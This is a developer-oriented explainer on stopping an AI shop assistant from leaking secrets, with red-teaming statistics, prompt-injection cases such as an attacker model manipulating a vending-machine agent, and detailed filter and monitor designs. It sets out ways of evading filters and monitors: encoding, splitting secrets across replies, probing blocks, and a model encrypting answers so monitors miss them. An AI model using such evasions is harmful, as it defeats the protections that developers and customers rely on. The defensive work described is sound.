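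Guo and colleagues tested extra safeguards, including monitors, rewritten replies and repeated instructions, against fixed lists of attacks. Some of these made the original model usefully more robust with only a small loss of capability. The trained model gained little robustness from any of them and lost more capability, and some safeguards made it worse on both measures. A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed list might therefore leave it out, even though it slows down an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

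### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the method the company now uses for its products. GPT-Red is an attacker model that learns alongside a varied group of defending models. It earns a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting attacks while still completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than most people. In a copy of an earlier contest, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI also set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The shop's assistant handles similar requests,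 and these attacks succeeded without any secret.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable released model, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. It resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%.

OpenAI ran these tests itself with GPT-Red's automated attacks, and it trained Astra by the same approach. The scores therefore measure resistance to a kind of attack the model had been trained against. They also measure obedience to higher-ranked instructions in general, so 0.01% isn't the rate at which Astra leaks secrets.

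The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads, with aims that include stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 0.21% failure rate OpenAI found in its own tests, that chance would be about 3% if the attempts were independent. The two tests used different attacks, so a developer should not assume that the lower rate applies to attacks OpenAI didn't generate.

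Assistants can also disclose data when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and recorded a 4.3% rate of data exfiltration (data sent where it shouldn't go). A written policy on when to ask for the user's approval barely changed Astra's rate, which was 4.5% with the policy, but it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI deliberately made these situations difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

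Smaller models, which a shop might choose because they are cheaper, do slightly worse. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October 2026. The journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on the instruction-hierarchy tests, and 97.13% and 95.80% on planted instructions. Luna's failure rate on planted instructions is 4.2%, about twenty times Astra's.

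Anthropic's published figures concern planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra's 8.5% is much higher, but the two companies may not have used the same attacks. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's product also scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions. Without those two protections, the success rate was 3.7%, so the model alone did not stop every attack.

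Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. But it also warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Google has published less information that developers could use for comparison. VentureBeat found that Google claims in Gemini 3's model card that the model resists injection better than earlier models, but gives no absolute attack rates.

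### From one attempt to a campaign

A shop cares whether anyone ever learns the secret, so it needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Astra's score of 99.99% on direct attacks leaves a failure rate of 0.01%, or *p* = 0.0001. Ten attempts would then succeed about 0.1% of the time, so a curious user who asks a few times is almost certain to fail. With 5,000 attempts, which a program could send, the chance is:

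1 − 0.9999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 0.39

If a model has a 0.01% chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 attempts is about 39%. This result is sensitive to small differences in the failure rate. A score that rounds to 99.99% could mean a failure rate anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, which puts the chance of at least one failure between about 22% and 53%.

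The larger difficulty is that attempts are not independent. The trial with paid attackers makes it possible to check the formula, since Guo and colleagues report the average number of attempts per task, the per-attempt rate and the share of tasks on which workers succeeded:

| System | Average attempts per task | Per-attempt rate | Success the formula predicts | Success observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
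| **GPT-5-Mini** | 33 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| **GPT-5-Mini-R** | 52 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| **GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor** | 43 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates success in every row. Rounding in the published per-attempt rates could explain the small gap in the last row, but not the gap in the middle row. Even allowing for rounding, the formula predicts between 17% and 21% for GPT-5-Mini-R.

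This pattern would appear if some secrets were harder to extract than others. Suppose that half of all secrets are impossible to extract and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts that attackers will extract 63% of secrets after 100 attempts on each. They would actually extract about 87% of the vulnerable secrets and none of the others, or 43% overall. Differences in attackers' skill and persistence also make the actual share lower than the formula predicts.

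The gap is much wider for an older Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan test, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, close to the reported rate, but over 99% for 100. Many of the targets evidently resisted attacks that repeatedly succeeded against others.

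This is only partly reassuring to a developer, who has one set of secrets to protect and doesn't know whether they are in the easy group. If they are, the chance of a leak over a long campaign is much higher than the average suggests. An average can also hide large differences between types of attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks overall, but for the class OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, the company says only that the success rate is now below 10%.

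An attacker can learn from each refusal which approaches to abandon, and can move a conversation gradually towards a request that the model would have refused at the start. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes an outside test of 15 models. Attacks in a single message succeeded 18.1% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 73.3% of the time. The rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 3.6% and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

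Cisco's test seems to have mainly covered harmful content, such as hate speech, and these models are no longer the latest, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would reveal a refund rule. But GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 on single messages and worse over whole conversations. A developer who chose between them by single-message score could have picked the one weaker against a persistent customer.

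## Building a filter that checks replies before release

Even a well-trained model occasionally reveals a secret, so a developer can also have a program check each reply before the customer receives it. OWASP prefers this kind of independent check to instructions in the system prompt.

The shop's developer should already have moved the refund token out of the prompt, but not every developer does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and got over 80% of them to reveal their system prompts. About half of the leaked prompts included instructions against leaking. Access secrets, such as keys to paid services, appeared in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. A filter could have stopped exact copies of those keys. A filter is also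 useful when the prompt contains no credentials, because one can still enter the conversation through an error message or a log file.

The developer gives the filter a list of secrets. The filter converts each reply to a standard form, searches it for the secrets, and then releases, edits or withholds the reply.

### Registering the secrets

A readable list of every secret would be worth stealing, so the filter should store fingerprints where it can. A fingerprint, or hash, is a fixed-length number calculated from a string. The same string always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody has a practical way to recover a long random string from its fingerprint. To look for the 32-character refund token, the filter calculates the fingerprint of every run of 32 consecutive characters in the reply and compares each result with the stored fingerprint. A 2,000-character reply has 1,969 such runs,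 which a computer can check in a few milliseconds.

Many companies already do something similar to stop staff from sending out confidential records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a tool that compares emails, files and chat messages with a table of up to 100 million rows. Customers upload only hashes, each calculated with a random value called a salt, which makes ready-made tables of hashes useless to an attacker. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* recommends calculating the hashes on one computer and uploading them from another, so that the readable table is never stored on an internet-connected machine. By contrast, AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter whose console shows the blocked phrases as plain text, so anyone with access to that page could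 read a token stored there.

Fingerprints give short secrets little protection. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, and anyone who obtains its fingerprint and salt can try them all. The developer can reduce this risk by using a hash that also requires a secret key and storing the key separately from the fingerprints.

The developer should register each value separately. GitHub, which hides secrets in the logs of its automation service, advises against storing several values together in a structured format such as JSON. If the filter held only the fingerprint of a whole file of passwords, it would miss a reply containing just one of them.

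The list must also include secrets that the current conversation isn't supposed to contain. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, GitHub can hide only the secrets that the current job uses. A filter with the same limitation would let a staff password through in a customer's chat. Customer records need an exception, because the filter has to allow the logged-in customer's own address. The list also has to stay up to date. If the shop refreshes it once a day, an address that a customer enters this morning may be unprotected until tomorrow.

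### Putting text into a standard form

The token could appear in capitals or with spaces between its characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, also has several versions of many letters and some characters that are invisible on screen. The filter removes these differences with code called a normaliser, which it applies to the secret before calculating the fingerprint and to every reply before searching it.

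For the refund token, the normaliser can:

- change all letters to lower case
- remove spaces, punctuation and invisible characters
- replace variant characters, such as the wide letters used in Japanese text, with ordinary ones

Unicode's standard conversion for the variants, NFKC, doesn't merge letters from different alphabets that only look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so the developer needs a separate table for those. Ignoring case still leaves about 6 × 10<sup>49</sup> possible tokens, far too many for an accidental match.

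Some commercial filters have defaults that suit swear words better than secrets. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a filter that ignores case but matches only whole words unless the developer changes the setting. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot builder, explains that its filter would catch "Crypto!" but not "cryptography". Whole-word matching avoids blocking a harmless word that contains an offensive one, but it would also miss a secret token with one extra letter at either end.

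The filter can also cover encodings that the developer anticipates, such as Base64, a common way of representing data as text. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025) announced that its scanner now recognises some credentials in this form. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so a token inside a longer text has three possible encoded forms, depending on where it starts. The developer has to register all three as additional strings, leaving out any characters at the ends that depend on the surrounding text.

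No list can cover every encoding a user might request. GitHub warns that redacting secrets from its logs is "not guaranteed" because there are many ways to transform a value.

The filter must also check the text as it will appear on the customer's screen. Chat pages often turn formatting marks into bold or italic type, so a search of the raw text could miss a token with such marks in the middle, even though the token would look complete to the customer.

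### Measuring overlap with a long text

A search for the whole system prompt would miss a copy with one sentence left out. For long texts, the filter can instead look for sequences of *k* consecutive words from the text. A text of *m* words contains *m* − *k* + 1 such sequences.

The filter can withhold a reply that contains more than a set share of the prompt's sequences, but this could let through a serious partial leak. A 1,000-word prompt contains 996 five-word sequences, and a reply that copies one 60-word paragraph contains only 56 of them, or less than 6%. With a threshold of 30%, the reply would pass even if that paragraph set out the refund policy. The developer can avoid this by registering each paragraph separately.

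Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a similar tool for standard forms. Administrators choose how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real copies. The original must have at least 256 characters, so the tool couldn't register a one-line rule.

A stricter filter withholds any reply that contains even one *k*-word sequence from the prompt, so no released reply can copy *k* or more consecutive words. However, a copy with every fifth word changed would pass a filter that looks for five-word sequences. A smaller *k* catches more copying but also blocks more replies that only share ordinary phrases with the prompt. Prompts often contain text that the assistant is supposed to repeat, such as opening hours, and the developer should exclude this text from the sequences the filter checks for.

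*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) tested a filter that withheld a reply if it contained the whole prompt or a long enough chunk of it. The tests covered all 45 combinations of five models, three collections of prompts and three types of attack. Without the filter, between 29% and 99% of extraction attempts succeeded. With it, the success rate was below 5% in 40 combinations, but in the worst case, on Llama 3, it fell only from 67% to 32%.

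All five weaker results came from the same collection of short prompts. An attempt counted as successful if the reply was very close in meaning to the prompt, so a reworded copy could pass the filter and still count. The test used a fixed set of attacks on models that are now old, so it shows that overlap matching can stop a lot of direct copying, but not how well it would work against an attacker who adapts.

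### Responding to a match

AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes two main responses to a match. The filter can block the whole reply and send a prepared message instead, or it can replace only the sensitive part with a label such as "{EMAIL}". Replacement works well for a summary that mentions someone's email address. If the refund token appears, the shop should block the whole reply, because another protection has failed and the rest of the text may contain more confidential material. The developer should then issue a new token and find out how the old one got into the conversation.

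The filter should also send staff an alert that identifies the secret and the conversation but doesn't include the secret itself. Even when AWS masks a value, the technical report it returns to the developer's software contains the original, so copying these reports into a log creates another store of secrets. The shop's software must also leave the blocked reply out of the conversation history, or it will send the token back to the model with the next message.

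Blocking a reply can reveal information. A user who notices which replies the filter withholds may be able to test guesses at a short code, although this wouldn't work for a long random token. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the software should withhold the reply. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the filter by making it fail.

### Planted markers

A canary is a random string that a developer plants in confidential text to detect copying. It has no other purpose, so no legitimate reply needs to include it. The shop could put a different 16-character canary in each section of its system prompt and register them all with the filter. If one appears in a reply, the filter blocks the reply, and the developer learns which section the model was copying.

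Canaries can also reveal leaks that the filter missed. If someone publishes the shop's prompt online, a search for the canary may find the copy. A developer who changes the canaries with every version of the prompt can also tell which version leaked. The prompt can also include a planted credential, which looks like a working password but gives access to nothing, and the login system raises an alert when anyone tries to use it.

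A canary only detects copying of text that includes it. A model that summarises the prompt will probably leave the canary out because it is a meaningless string, and a user can ask for a single sentence of the prompt that doesn't contain one. If no canary appears in a month of replies, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has learned the prompt's contents.

### Checking a reply while it streams

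Most assistants stream their replies, showing text in pieces as the model generates it. If the filter checks each piece separately, it can miss a secret that is split between two pieces. For example, if it checks 50 characters at a time, a 32-character token that starts at a random position has a 62% chance of being split, because only 19 of the 50 possible starting positions in a piece leave room for the whole token.

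One solution is to wait for the whole reply before checking it, as the gateway software Bifrost does when it uses AWS's checks on streamed output. If the model writes 200 characters a second, a customer would wait ten seconds for the first word of a 2,000-character reply.

The filter can be much faster if it holds back only the end of the text. For a secret of *L* characters, it does the following:

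1. Add each new character to the text so far and search for a complete match.
2. If there is a match, stop and release nothing more.
3. If there isn't, release everything except the last *L* − 1 characters.
4. When the reply ends, release the rest if the final search finds nothing.

For the refund token, the filter holds back 31 characters. Once the model has generated 100 characters with no match, the customer has received the first 69. If the token starts at character 70, it is complete at character 101, and the filter finds it before releasing any part of it. At 200 characters a second, the delay is about 0.16 seconds.

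This works wherever the secret starts. A secret that starts at position *i* is complete only when the model generates the character at position *i* + *L* − 1. Just before that, the filter has released the characters up to position *i* − 1, so it is still holding the secret's first character.

If the normaliser removes spaces, the filter must count only the remaining characters when deciding how much text to hold back. Otherwise a user could get the assistant to put so many spaces in the token that the filter releases its beginning before its end arrives. The filter must also hold back enough text to catch the longest registered form, which means 63 characters if that form is a 64-character encoding of the token. To catch eight-word sequences, it holds back the last seven complete words and any unfinished one. A threshold based on a share of the whole prompt doesn't work as well with streaming,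 because the filter may release much of the copied text before the reply reaches the threshold.

Similar code already runs in software that serves language models. vLLM lets developers specify stop strings, which end a reply when they appear, and it holds back one character fewer than the longest stop string contains. The library documented in Docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0* holds back the full length of the longest stop string and searches for all of them in a single pass with the Aho–Corasick algorithm. This algorithm needs the strings in readable form, so a developer who uses it to filter secrets should load the secrets from a vault and keep them only in memory.

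Stop strings alone are not a reliable secret filter. In vLLM, a developer can set a minimum reply length, and the software doesn't look for stop strings until the reply has passed that length, so a secret near the beginning could go out unchecked.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check streamed text. The default mode scans each part before sending it, which adds some delay. The other mode sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so a customer may receive a secret before the filter finds it. A developer who wants a guarantee that text is scanned before customers receive it must use the default mode.

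AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for the company's agent service. Before relying on this default, a developer should register a harmless test string and check that the filter catches it when it spans two intervals. Short intervals may also weaken AWS's built-in detection of personal data, which works better with more context.

### Secrets spread over several replies

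An attacker can ask for half the token in one reply and the other half in the next. A filter that checks each reply separately will pass both. The developer can make the filter remember the end of the previous reply, but this works only if nothing separates the two halves, and each reply is likely to contain other words.

A better method is to register shorter pieces of the token as well. The refund token contains 21 overlapping 12-character pieces. If the filter blocks any reply that contains one, a user can't get 12 consecutive characters of the token in a recognisable form, however many replies he requests. He could still collect the token in shorter pieces. Registering those too would make this harder, but pieces of only a few characters also appear by chance in harmless replies, which the filter would then block.

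With a long prompt, the filter can keep a running total of the prompt's sequences that a user has received. If it only limited each reply to 30% of them, four replies could reveal the whole prompt. The filter should keep this total for each account, because a user could reset a per-conversation total by starting a new conversation. A per-account total won't stop a group of people who use separate accounts and combine what they learn.

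### How many harmless replies the filter blocks

Suppose the shop also has a four-digit door code and its assistant sends 100,000 replies a day. Each reply contains two random four-digit numbers, and each number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the code. The filter will block about 20 harmless replies a day:

100,000 × 2 × 1/10,000 = 20

If the code really leaks once a month, staff will receive about 600 false alarms for every real one and may start ignoring them.

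Numbers in real replies are less evenly spread, because years and prices appear often. A code of 2026 would match the current year, and if one reply in 50 mentions the year, the filter will block 2,000 replies a day. The normaliser can make this worse by removing decimal points, so that a price of £19.99 matches the code 1999. Longer numbers add more matches if the filter searches inside them, since an eight-digit order number contains five four-digit sequences.

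The table compares several secrets, assuming 100,000 replies a day:

| What the filter looks for | Assumed content of each reply | Harmless replies blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Four-digit code**, whole numbers only | Two random four-digit numbers | About 20 |
| **Four-digit code**, anywhere in a number | The same, plus a random eight-digit order number | About 70 |
| **Any six-character piece of the refund token** | 2,000 random letters and digits | About 2.5 |
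| **Any 12-character piece of the refund token** | 2,000 random letters and digits | About one in a billion |
| **Random 128-bit token**, written as 32 hexadecimal digits | 2,000 random hexadecimal digits | About 6 × 10<sup>−31</sup> |
| **"£200"** | A 1% chance of mentioning this amount | 1,000 |

Searching for a random 128-bit token causes practically no false alarms. The table probably overstates the problem for shorter pieces, because ordinary sentences rarely mix letters and digits the way tokens do.

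No string filter can protect the £200 rule, because it would also block ordinary replies about £200 lamps and £200 refunds, making the assistant much less useful. The shop can lengthen the door code to make accidental matches less likely, but it can't do that with a fact like the £200 rule.

Some secrets are easier to protect if the filter also checks the surrounding text. Microsoft's exact-match tool first looks for a main item, such as a social security number, and then for supporting details nearby, such as the person's surname. The shop could do the same with a postcode and a house number. Microsoft also suggests combining a strict rule, which flags a few items only if they match real records, with a looser one, which flags a large number of items if they have the right format.

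Filters that judge replies statistically can make many more mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested one called PromptKeeper, which uses the probabilities of a reply's words to estimate whether it reveals the system prompt. With PromptKeeper, a small Llama 3.1 model's answers to ordinary questions scored 5.57 out of 10 for quality, compared with at least 7.13 with defences that only added text to the prompt. They attributed the drop to false alarms, because the answers varied more than the method assumed.

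A developer can measure false alarms before they affect customers. AWS has a setting that reports matches without blocking anything, and running it on a week of real conversations will show how many harmless replies the filter would have stopped.

### What the filter guarantees

Let *N* be the normaliser. The filter guarantees that *N*(*s*) doesn't appear in *N*(*r*) for any registered secret *s* and any released reply *r*, so no released reply contains a registered string in any form that the normaliser handles. The guarantee doesn't extend to leaks that contain no matching string.

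The guarantee holds only if every reply passes through the filter and the code is correct. The software must also release exactly the text that the filter checked, because a later step that decodes or reformats the text could restore a secret. In AWS's service, the guarantee can apply only to the exact phrases and patterns a developer enters, because AWS describes its built-in detection of names, addresses and other personal data as probabilistic.

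Some output may never reach the filter. AWS's filter for personal data doesn't check the information a model passes to a tool, so the tool could write a customer's email address to a file unmasked. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the checks also exclude the model's reasoning.

The developer can test the filter thoroughly without a model. A short program can insert a harmless registered string at every position in a set of sample replies, in each form that the normaliser covers, and stream the replies through the filter in pieces of different sizes. If any part of the string gets through, the code has a bug.

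## What a string filter cannot see, and what can be added

A string filter does not catch a summary of the system prompt, or a reply that lets a customer work out the £200 rule. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, found that a word-overlap filter stopped verbatim copying but not restated text, and that it did worse with more capable models. The same filter may therefore protect less after a developer upgrades the assistant's model.

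### Filtering by meaning

The next step is a filter that judges what a reply means, though *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such filter can be perfect if it sees only the reply. The paper is about harmful content such as malware, but its argument applies equally to secrets.

The argument has two premises. First, if a reply is forbidden, any reversible coding of it that the user can decode must be forbidden too, because the user learns the same thing from it. Second, the model can apply any coding the user asks for. For any forbidden reply and any allowed reply, some coding turns the first into the second, so a string filter cannot distinguish the allowed reply given as an ordinary answer from the same text used to encode the forbidden one. To be safe, the filter would have to forbid the allowed reply as well. The same reasoning applies to every other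 allowed reply, so the only consistent policies are to allow every possible text or to allow none.

The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show how often a real one fails. An attacker usually doesn't know the secret or the list of allowed replies, so he can't choose a coding that turns the secret into an allowed reply. He has to use a general-purpose coding, and its output rarely looks like a sentence about parcels. So a shop can block replies that aren't ordinary prose in a language it supports.

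The second premise was doubtful in 2023 because models often made mistakes with encodings, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to fix this. Their revised version, *Position* (2024), includes an exchange in which GPT-4-turbo encrypted its unsafe answers and other models didn't recognise them as harmful. Developers should therefore not rely on the model making such mistakes.

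Two other limits on the theorem are more useful to a developer. It doesn't cover a monitor that also reads the user's messages and may detect a request to disguise the answer. It also assumes a model that cooperates with such requests, not one trained to refuse them. Unlike a string filter, a filter that judges meaning offers no guarantee once an attacker has gotten the model to cooperate, so it works best alongside a model that rarely does.

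### Why one reply can't show that nothing leaked

Even a filter that understood a reply perfectly could not detect an inferred leak from the reply alone. Suppose a customer asks for a £210 refund and the assistant answers that a member of staff will look at her request. The same answer reveals that the limit is below £210 if the shop sends only refunds above £200 to staff, but reveals nothing about a limit if it sends every refund to staff.

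What matters is how the assistant would have answered if the secret had been different. Let *A*(*s*, *q*) be the assistant's reply to a conversation *q* when the secret is *s*. A developer might want either of two things:

- **No copy:** *A*(*s*, *q*) does not contain *s*.
- **No influence:** *A*(*s*, *q*) = *A*(*s*′, *q*) for every conversation *q* and every other value *s*′ that the secret could have had.

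A program that knows *s* can check the first requirement by reading one reply. To check the second, it would have to compare that reply with the ones the assistant would have given if the secret had been different, but the assistant never gave those replies. Computer scientists call the second requirement noninterference. It dates from 1982 and originally meant that one group's commands on a shared computer should have no effect on what another group could see. Language models generate text partly at random, so for an assistant the requirement is that changing the secret must not change the probability of any reply.

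This also explains why a filter can enforce one requirement and not the other. A reply that copies the token breaks the first requirement when the token's last character arrives, and the filter can stop the reply there. The second requirement concerns the whole set of conversations the assistant could have, so there is no moment in any single conversation at which it is broken. A requirement on a whole set of possible runs is called a hyperproperty. A filter can still enforce a stricter requirement that guarantees noninterference, such as sending every customer the same sentence at the same speed, but only by blocking a great many harmless replies.

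A developer can look for leaks before launch by running two copies of the assistant, one with a £200 limit and one with a £300 limit, and asking both each question many times. If the answers to a question differ consistently between the copies, they reveal something about the limit. Finding no difference across 1,000 questions doesn't rule out a leak on a question that wasn't tested.

The problem is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a program from passing information to anyone but its caller. A program can leak information without a hidden connection by encoding it in output it is supposed to produce, such as a bill. Lampson also noted that such a leak generally leaves no sign.

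Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out in *PromptKeeper* that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model, which would defeat its purpose. If a secret has to affect the assistant's behaviour, the developer can only limit how much the replies reveal and how quickly.

### How many answers it takes

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so *k* such answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> secrets. An attacker therefore needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* answers to identify one secret among *N* with certainty.

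A six-digit code has a million possible values, and log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000 is about 19.9. Twenty truthful answers can be enough to fix the code, if each one rules out half of the remaining values. Nineteen can't guarantee it, because they distinguish only 524,288 values. A random 128-bit token needs at least 128 answers. The last column of the table assumes that the assistant can send only 16 different replies, each of which carries at most four bits:

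| Secret | Bits | Fewest yes-or-no answers | Fewest replies from a set of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund limit**, a whole number of pounds up to £1,000 | 10.0 | 10 | 3 |
| **Four-digit door code** | 13.3 | 14 | 4 |
| **Six-digit code** | 19.9 | 20 | 5 |
| **Random 128-bit token** | 128 | 128 | 32 |
| **The shop's refund token**, 32 random letters and digits | 190.5 | 191 | 48 |

These are minimums, and an attacker reaches them only if the assistant answers well-chosen questions. If he guesses whole six-digit codes instead, the answer is almost always no and gives him about 0.00002 bits on average, so he would need around 500,000 guesses on average. A login page that checks only complete codes and locks after five failures gives him a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code, whereas an assistant that answers questions about parts of the code could reveal it in one short conversation.

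The bound also gives little protection when the assistant writes freely, because a single paragraph can contain the whole refund token. Counting replies protects a secret only when something else limits how much each reply can reveal.

### A visible block is also an answer

If a filter blocks true statements about a secret and lets false ones through, a user can learn the secret from the blocks. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an assistant that drafted emails and had a confidential limit of 100 words. One version of their defence returned an empty reply whenever it detected a leak. When they had the assistant state possible limits between 20 and 200, guesses near 100 produced empty replies and the others produced normal ones. The pattern appeared however strictly they set the detector.

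A filter that blocked any statement that the refund limit was £200 would have the same weakness, because it would let through a statement that the limit was £150.

The shop can avoid the problem by blocking every statement about a refund limit, whether true or false. The decision to block then doesn't depend on the secret, so it can't confirm a guess, and the filter doesn't need to contain the number. The filter will also block some harmless replies, such as an explanation of another company's refund policy.

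Jiang and colleagues hide the fact that a reply was blocked. When their full defence detects a leak, it discards the reply and generates another using a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email experiment, guesses near 100 then produced the same kind of result as the others.

An attentive user may still notice the replacement if the shop assistant suddenly answers like a general chatbot or takes twice as long to reply. The shop could make the change less obvious by keeping its prompt and removing only the £200 rule. It would also have to stop the model from inventing a limit, since a customer might act on it.

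### Monitors that judge meaning

A model-based monitor can catch reworded and translated secrets. The simplest kind converts the prompt and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Jiang and colleagues tested one trained mainly on English text and found that it could miss translated replies. A developer should therefore test a monitor in every language the assistant can write, including those the shop doesn't officially support.

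A second language model, used as a monitor, is more flexible because the developer can ask it a specific question. "Does this reply state or imply an amount above which staff handle refunds?" is probably easier to answer than "Does this reply contain anything confidential?" The monitor should return only a pass or a fail to the shop's software, because an explanation could leak the secret if it reached the customer.

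Each check by the monitor requires another model call and delays the reply. The software also has to hold back whole sentences, or the whole reply, because the monitor can't judge text until its meaning is complete. Like a string filter, the monitor also blocks some replies wrongly.

The trial with paid attackers tentatively suggested that a monitor makes leaks less likely, but a monitor is a learned model and can't guarantee that a secret stays hidden. Checking the whole conversation helps when a user spreads questions over several messages, but the monitor still has no access to what the user learned from another account or from a friend.

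### Statistical leak tests

PromptKeeper, Jiang and colleagues' statistical filter, tests whether the secret prompt influenced a reply. It relies on the idea that a model can easily predict a copy or translation of a prompt it has just read.

The test works as follows:

1. Before launch, the developer generates one set of replies with the secret prompt and another without it.
2. For each reply *r* with *n* pieces of text, the developer calculates the average log-probability of each piece, given the secret prompt *p*, the question *q* and the pieces before it: *M* = (1/*n*) Σ log P(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *p*, *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).
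3. The developer fits a curve to the scores of each set, *g*<sub>with</sub> and *g*<sub>without</sub>.
4. For each new reply, the software calculates *g*<sub>with</sub>(*M*) / *g*<sub>without</sub>(*M*). If the ratio is below a chosen threshold, the software releases the reply. Otherwise it treats the reply as a leak and generates a replacement.

The developer sets the threshold by choosing α, the target share of leaking replies that the test wrongly passes. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 5%. α doesn't directly control the rate of false alarms. The 5% figure is also based on ordinary replies written with the prompt, so an attacker who produces unusual replies may get more than 5% of leaks through.

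Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, scoring the word overlap between the true prompt and what attackers recovered. With a small Llama 3.1 model and no defence, hostile questions produced an average score of 56.3. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it only to 55.6. PromptKeeper lowered it to 13.2, close to the 12.6 that attackers scored when the model had no secret prompt. Attacks using only ordinary questions, such as what the assistant could do, scored 33.6 without PromptKeeper, 24.5 with it and 22.0 with no secret prompt, so some information about the prompt apparently still leaked in ordinary conversation.

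PromptKeeper did less well in an independent test. Yang and colleagues rated leakage from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. PromptKeeper scored about 2.5 on two small models, whereas every defence that only added text to the prompt scored above 5. But on the Llama 3.1 model that Jiang and colleagues had used, PromptKeeper scored 5.85, slightly worse than the best text-only defence at 5.63. Yang and colleagues used 200 hostile questions for each model, including some that a program had optimised, while the original study used 16. This difference in attacks may explain much of the gap between the two studies' results, and it makes the near-perfect original result hard to rely on.

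The loss of quality that Yang and colleagues found comes partly from the method itself. A reply that obeys the system prompt depends on it, as a leak does, so a test for dependence tends to flag both. Developers can raise α to keep more of the obedient replies, but more leaks will then pass.

Developers can't get the full probabilities that the test needs from many hosted models. The curves are also specific to one prompt, so a shop that inserts the date or a customer's details into its prompt would have to re-estimate the curves, or prepare them in advance for a small set of prompt templates. Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither shows how well the test would work on a leading model of 2026.

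### Fixed reply templates

A developer can go much further and restrict the assistant to an approved list of replies. Glukhov and colleagues describe templates with gaps for details such as a name or a date. In the shop, the model would choose "Your parcel will arrive on [date]", and ordinary code would fill in the date from the logged-in customer's order.

This prevents paraphrased, translated and encoded copies of a secret, because the model no longer writes the text. Staff can read every template before launch and confirm that none contains a secret. The code must fill the gaps from records that the customer is allowed to see, because the model could leak a secret through any gap it filled with free text.

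But the model still chooses which template to send, and that choice can reveal information. Glukhov and colleagues show that in the worst case, a choice between two permitted replies is enough to reveal any secret, one bit at a time, if the user can keep asking and the model cooperates. Only limiting the model to a single permitted reply would prevent this completely. With 16 templates, revealing a six-digit code could take as few as five replies, and a 128-bit token would take at least 32.

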